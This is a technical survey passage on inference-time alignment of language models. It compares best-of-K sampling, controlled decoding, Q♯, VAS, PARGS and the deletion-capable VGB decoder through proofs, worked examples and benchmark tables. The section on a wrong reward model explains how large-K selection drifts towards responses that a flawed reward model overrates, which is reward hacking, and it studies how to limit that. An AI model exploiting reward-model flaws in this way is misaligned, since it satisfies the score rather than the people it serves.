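In real language models, each token depends on earlier ones. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extended the result to models whose next token depends on a limited stretch of recent text. They proved that the per-token gap between best-of-K and the optimal policy shrinks to zero, though the total gap for a long response may still grow. The proof assumes that the reward is a sum of scores for local parts of the response, which is rarely true of rewards for safety or helpfulness.

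Both proofs also let K grow exponentially with the length of the response, whereas blockwise selection can keep K small. Best-of-50 on a 96-token response has a KL bound of about 0.03 per token. Matching that rate over 1,000 tokens would take best-of-K tens of trillions of samples. Blockwise CD would need only K = 6, which gives a KL bound of 0.96 per block, or about 31 over 32 blocks.

For short responses, a few samples capture most of the gain. Beirami and colleagues proved that best-of-K's win rate against the base model is at most K/(K + 1) when the same reward selects the response and decides the winner. If you draw K + 1 responses and give K to best-of-K and one to the base model, the base model has a one in K + 1 chance of getting the best response, assuming no ties. The limit is 86% for K = 6 and 98% for K = 50.

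### When the reward model is wrong

All of these results measure success by the reward model's score. The CD preprint argued that best-of-K is less prone to reward hacking because it chooses among responses that are likely under the base model. That is true for small K, but the protection weakens as K grows. Suppose one response in 1,000 is bad but gets the highest score because of a flaw in the reward model. Best-of-6 will return such a response 0.6% of the time, best-of-50 about 5%, and best-of-1,000 about 63%.

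Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, made this precise. Let ε be the reward model's typical error on the base model's responses (the root of the mean squared error), and let C measure how heavily a better policy relies on responses that are rare under the base model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and K is large enough, best-of-K's shortfall in true reward against that policy is at most of the order of

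$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{K} + \varepsilon\sqrt{K}$$

The first term shrinks as K grows because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response. The second grows because a larger sample is also more likely to include a response that the reward model badly overrates. The best K balances the two, but an operator usually doesn't know ε or C, and both vary from prompt to prompt. Even with the best K, the worst-case shortfall scales with ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method's scales with ε. Huang and colleagues designed a sampling method that reaches this limit by guarding against overrated outliers. Its guarantee does not weaken as the number of samples grows.

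In their experiments, the damage depended heavily on the reward model. They applied best-of-K with K = 8,192 to Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell 5.6% below the base model's with a weak 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, but rose by 13.1% with a 7-billion-parameter one. Their own method avoided the loss with the weak model but was often statistically indistinguishable from best-of-K elsewhere. They think the results were similar because the answers were either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-K is nearly optimal in that case.

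*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) defends best-of-K on different grounds. When the goal is a high win rate rather than a high average reward, as in the CD experiments on human preferences, best-of-K with a well-chosen K is both computationally and statistically optimal. It is still vulnerable to reward hacking when K is too large, and the paper proposes a regularized version to prevent this.

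## Does controlled decoding find the best policy, and what if its scorer is wrong?

Tokenwise CD finds the best policy for its own objective, but Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that this token-by-token formulation is "more restrictive" than the whole-response formulation used in RLHF and DPO. It scores each token as if the base model would write the rest of the response, even though CD steers every later token too.

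### Averaging before or after the exponential

The best policy under RLHF gives each complete response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). To find how that policy chooses its next token z, add up the probabilities of all the responses that begin with the text so far, s, followed by z:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(z \mid s) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid s)\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid sz)}\big[ e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \big]$$

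With λ = 1/β, CD uses

$$\pi_{\mathrm{CD}}(z \mid s) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid s)\; e^{\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid sz)}[\, r(x,y) \,]/\beta}$$

CD averages the rewards and then takes the exponential, while the RLHF optimum takes the exponential of each reward and then averages. Exponentials grow quickly, so a few excellent completions can dominate the RLHF average. The RLHF optimum therefore favours a token that leaves a small chance of a very high reward, which makes sense because later steering can turn that small chance into a large one. The two formulas agree if each token determines the final reward, and nearly agree when steering is weak.

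*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a response of at most two choices. Going left always earns a reward of 0.1. Going right leads to a second choice, where the base model takes a path worth 1 only 5% of the time and otherwise gets nothing, so its average reward there is 0.05.

Suppose the base model goes left half the time and right half the time, and β = 0.1. CD gives the left a weight of e^(0.1/0.1) = 2.72 and the right e^(0.05/0.1) = 1.65, so it goes left 62% of the time. The RLHF optimum gives the left the same weight but gives the right 0.05 × e^10 + 0.95 ≈ 1,102, so it goes left about 0.2% of the time.

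CD undervalues the right branch because its scores don't account for its own later steering. If it does go right, then 99.9% of the time it takes the path with a reward of 1, as the optimal policy would.

| Policy | Goes left | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward − 0.1 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 0.075 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Tokenwise CD | 62% | 0.44 | 1.16 | 0.32 |
| RLHF optimum | 0.2% | 1.00 | 3.65 | 0.63 |

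The optimal policy diverges further from the base model than CD does here, but CD also earns less at equal divergence. If β were raised until the RLHF-optimal policy matched CD's divergence of 1.16, that policy would earn about 0.53. Stronger steering eventually lowers CD's reward. As β approaches zero, CD always goes left and earns 0.1, while the optimal policy earns 1.

Zhou and colleagues also conclude that CD can drift further than the optimum if the base model rarely goes left. Their calculation leaves out the second choice, where the optimum has to take a path that the base model takes only 5% of the time. When that choice is included, CD drifts further in the limit only if the base model goes right more than 20 times as often as left.

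Short blocks cause the same problem for blockwise CD. Mudgal and colleagues say they did not design it to solve the whole-response objective optimally. With K = 6 and one choice per block, it goes left unless all six samples go right, and earns 0.10 on average, compared with 0.23 for best-of-6 over complete responses. This may be one reason shorter blocks generally gave a worse trade-off in the original experiments.

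### How much does the gap cost?

Zhou and colleagues' method, Q♯, steers with the RLHF formula. Its scorer predicts the whole distribution of final rewards instead of just the average, so the decoder can compute the average exponentiated reward for any β. The training data also differ, because the steered model writes the beginning of each response and the base model finishes it. The scorer therefore learns from the kind of prefixes it will score in use.

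The researchers compared Q♯ with tokenwise CD on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition math problems. A 1-billion-parameter scorer steered 8-billion-parameter base models.

| Test and base model | Base accuracy | CD accuracy | Q♯ accuracy | CD's KL | Q♯'s KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
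| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

CD and Q♯ differ little in accuracy. The MATH test had 500 problems, so a difference of 2.2 points is 11 problems. The two methods differ much more clearly in drift, since CD's KL divergence is two to three times as high as Q♯'s.

The tree example can't explain these results, because its problem came from a choice between a safe reward of 0.1 and a risky reward of 1. A mathematics answer gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If p is the base model's chance of reaching the right answer after a given token, CD's weight for the token is e^(p/β) and the RLHF weight is 1 − p + p × e^(1/β). Both weights increase with p, so they rank the tokens in the same order.

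CD and RLHF differ in how strongly they favor better tokens. Let p be the probability that a token leads to a correct answer. With β = 0.1, raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies CD's weight by 2.72 but the RLHF weight by only 1.12. For the same difference in p, CD steers as strongly between two good tokens as between two bad ones, which probably accounts for some of its extra drift. For right-or-wrong tasks, a developer could therefore keep a CD scorer and change only the decoding formula.

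Some of Q♯'s lead may come from how it was trained. In validation tests, predicting the distribution rather than fitting the average by squared error added 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH. A second round of data collection added another 1.2 points on GSM8K and 1.1 on MATH.

CD did about as well as Q♯ on a path-finding task. The model was given a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and had to write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. Ordinary next-token training had taught it the shortcut of picking a first step at random and following that branch to the end, which works 20% of the time with five branches. Q♯ and CD brought accuracy close to 100%. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, and RPO, a variant of DPO, did no better than the shortcut, and DPO's accuracy fell to zero. CD's assumption about the base model does little harm here, because the base model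 reliably follows the branch after the first step, so the outcome is nearly certain from then on.

### Two related methods

Another possible fix is to estimate values with an already aligned model. *Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) takes ten candidate tokens at each step, has an aligned model finish the response from each, and scores the results. In the tree example, an aligned model would usually find the path worth 1, so this method would value the right branch correctly. But it doesn't reproduce the RLHF optimum either, because it starts from the aligned model's probabilities and tilts them towards the reward again.

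GPT-4 rated responses from Chakraborty and colleagues' method at least as highly as CD's for 65% to 67% of prompts in three setups. However, they did not have CD's code and used an approximation of it without a trained adapter module, so the result is weak evidence about CD with a good prefix scorer. Their method also takes a lot of compute, since a 500-token answer would need 5,000 extra completions.

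Value Augmented Sampling (VAS) is much closer to CD. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) developed it independently in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, and it uses the same formula, with the base model's average reward in the exponent. They present this formula as the solution to the whole-response problem, but the tree example shows that it isn't.

Yet VAS worked well in Han and colleagues' tests with 7-billion-parameter Llama models. Comparing summaries, GPT-4 chose VAS over PPO 60% of the time and over best-of-128 49% of the time. In dialogue on the HH data, VAS beat DPO 55% of the time and again came close to best-of-128. Han and colleagues estimate that VAS needed at most a sixth of best-of-128's computation. The dialogue comparison with PPO is less informative because they could not get PPO to train stably with any of three implementations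 and more than 20 settings.

These results are much better than those of tokenwise CD in the original HH experiment. One possible reason is that VAS uses the slower kind of scorer, which processes the text once for each candidate token. Han and colleagues had trouble training the faster kind, and Zhou and colleagues found the slower kind about one point more accurate on both mathematics tests.

### What happens when the scores are wrong?

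Better scorers seem to produce better text. When Han and colleagues increased the training data from 32,000 to 96,000 examples, the scorer's mean squared error fell from 0.852 to 0.676, and the steered model's average reward rose from 0.287 to 0.411.

Using an ordinary reward model as the scorer is riskier, because its training constrains only the scores of finished responses. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such a model can give unfinished responses any score. For example, it could score every prefix zero and still fit the data perfectly. Steering with it would then change nothing until the last token.

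Their remedy, like CD, uses a separate prefix scorer, but they train it by comparing the first i tokens of a preferred response with the first i tokens of a rejected one. The scorer learns to give the preferred response's prefix a higher score. Its scores reflect how responses in the preference data turned out, whoever wrote them, so training needs no samples from the base model. But the scores don't estimate how the base model would continue a prefix.

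With GPT-2 Large summarizing Reddit posts, the PARGS method earned an average reward of 2.36, compared with 0.32 for CD and −0.11 for the unsteered model. GPT-4 preferred PARGS's summaries to CD's 75% of the time. On UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions, PARGS scored 0.21 and CD −0.04, but best-of-10 scored 1.15.

The same experiments suggest that the theorem describes a worst case. ARGS, which scores prefixes with a reward model trained on full responses, reached 1.57 on the summaries, well above CD. A real network evidently applies some of what it learned about finished text to unfinished text. Rashid and colleagues tested CD only with the CD-FUDGE scorer, and each average comes from 100 responses, so the size of CD's deficit is uncertain.

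### Small errors in long responses

Even a fairly accurate scorer can skew the decoder's output if its errors are all in the same direction. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three letters. The base model writes a, b and c equally often, and a response is valid if it contains no c. An ideal decoder would write a and b equally often and never write c. If the scorer overrates every prefix that ends in a by 10%, the decoder writes a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%.

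In a 100-letter response, this bias produces about 52 a's instead of 50. The standard deviation is about 5, so the bias is hard to notice. In a 10,000-letter response, it produces about 5,238 a's instead of 5,000, and the standard deviation is only 50. Given one response, the best possible test would correctly identify which decoder wrote it about 59% of the time at 100 letters and 99% at 10,000.

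Every response in this example is still valid, so the error doesn't lower the reward. But it changes which valid responses appear, and so shifts the balance among them that the KL penalty was meant to preserve.

Rohatgi and colleagues analyse a decoder that multiplies the base model's probabilities by the scores, just as the RLHF formula multiplies them by average exponentials of the reward. CD puts its scores in an exponent, which makes it sensitive to small absolute errors. With λ = 10, overrating a token by 0.01 raises its odds by about 10%.

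Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the bound on the damage from scorer errors doesn't grow with length if each of the scorer's estimates exactly equals the average of its estimates one token later. CD-Q trains its scorer towards a similar consistency, but for average rewards rather than average exponentiated rewards, and a trained network achieves it only approximately.

### Letting the decoder delete

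Errors can also occur when the scorer detects a bad token too late, for example only after the model has written the next one. A decoder that only moves forward can't go back and remove the bad token, so Rohatgi and colleagues let their decoder delete tokens.

At each step, their algorithm, VGB, either adds a token or deletes the last one. The weight for adding a token is its base probability times the score of the extended text. The weight for deleting is the score of the current text. If the scores are exact, the weights for all possible additions sum to the weight for deleting, so adding and deleting are equally likely. If the current text is overrated, deletion becomes more likely. In the three-letter example, VGB deletes the last letter about 51.2% of the time when it is an a and about 48.8% of the time when it is a b, which counteracts the scorer's bias.

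If the algorithm has the exact reward for finished responses, and the scorer's errors on unfinished ones stay within a fixed factor, the distribution of finished responses can be made as close as desired to the correct one. But the number of steps grows at least as fast as the square of the response length, so a response ten times as long could need a hundred times as many steps.

Rohatgi and colleagues compared the method with blockwise CD on bracket sequences, in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. They trained a small language model mostly on square brackets, then gave it an unusual prefix made only of round brackets. The table shows results for 3,000 completions per method, generated without access to the true reward. Each step generates or deletes one token.

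| Method | Steps per response | Correct | Different correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Tokenwise steering without deletion | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Blockwise, K = 8, 1-token blocks | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Blockwise, K = 32, 8-token blocks | 544 | 89.9% | 70 |
| Blockwise, K = 32, 16-token blocks | 544 | 58.4% | 130 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

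Someone who wants one correct answer would do better with blockwise selection at K = 8, which was more accurate than VGB and took about a third as many steps. But it found only 18 different correct answers, while VGB found 137. No blockwise setting matched VGB on both accuracy and variety. The momentum variant, which moves back and forth less, used much less compute, but in a separate test it matched the correct distribution no better than steering without deletion.

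Deletion also conflicts with streaming, one of CD's main attractions, because an application can't show users text as it is generated if the decoder may later remove it.

### Computation and the base model's limits

Steering without deletion adds relatively little computation when the scorer is much smaller than the base model, as Deng and Raffel also found. When Rashid and colleagues scored ten candidates per token, the scoring added 4.3 times the base model's computation for GPT-2 Large but 0.47 times for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Best-of-10 always adds nine times. A small scorer can still help a very large model. Zhou and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter scorer raised the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%.

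If computation is plentiful, using a scorer to choose among finished answers may work better than using it to steer a single answer. Zhou and colleagues used Q♯'s scorer to pick the best of eight unsteered answers. Accuracy reached 85.9% on GSM8K with Llama 3 and 54.0% on MATH with Llama 3.1, compared with 78.4% and 46.7% for a single steered answer. Steering the eight answers as well barely improved accuracy.

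Steering also depends on the base model producing good candidate tokens. Han and colleagues steered GPT-3.5's use of a home-search tool by reweighting the five most likely tokens that OpenAI's interface revealed at each step. Steering alone raised the success rate from 17.4% to 27.9%. One worked example in the prompt raised it to 62.8% without steering and 84.5% with it. Steering added more once the prompt had made good tokens more likely.

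Strict rules can force a decoder to choose bad candidates. Rohatgi and colleagues asked a small Qwen model for a sentence without the letter "e", a rule that only 6 of 10,000 unsteered responses satisfied. A decoder that blocked every token containing an "e" wrote about someone buying "two hamburgars" because, once it had started the word, it could not finish it correctly. VGB could go back and choose another word, and GPT-4o-mini judged its sentences to be more coherent.
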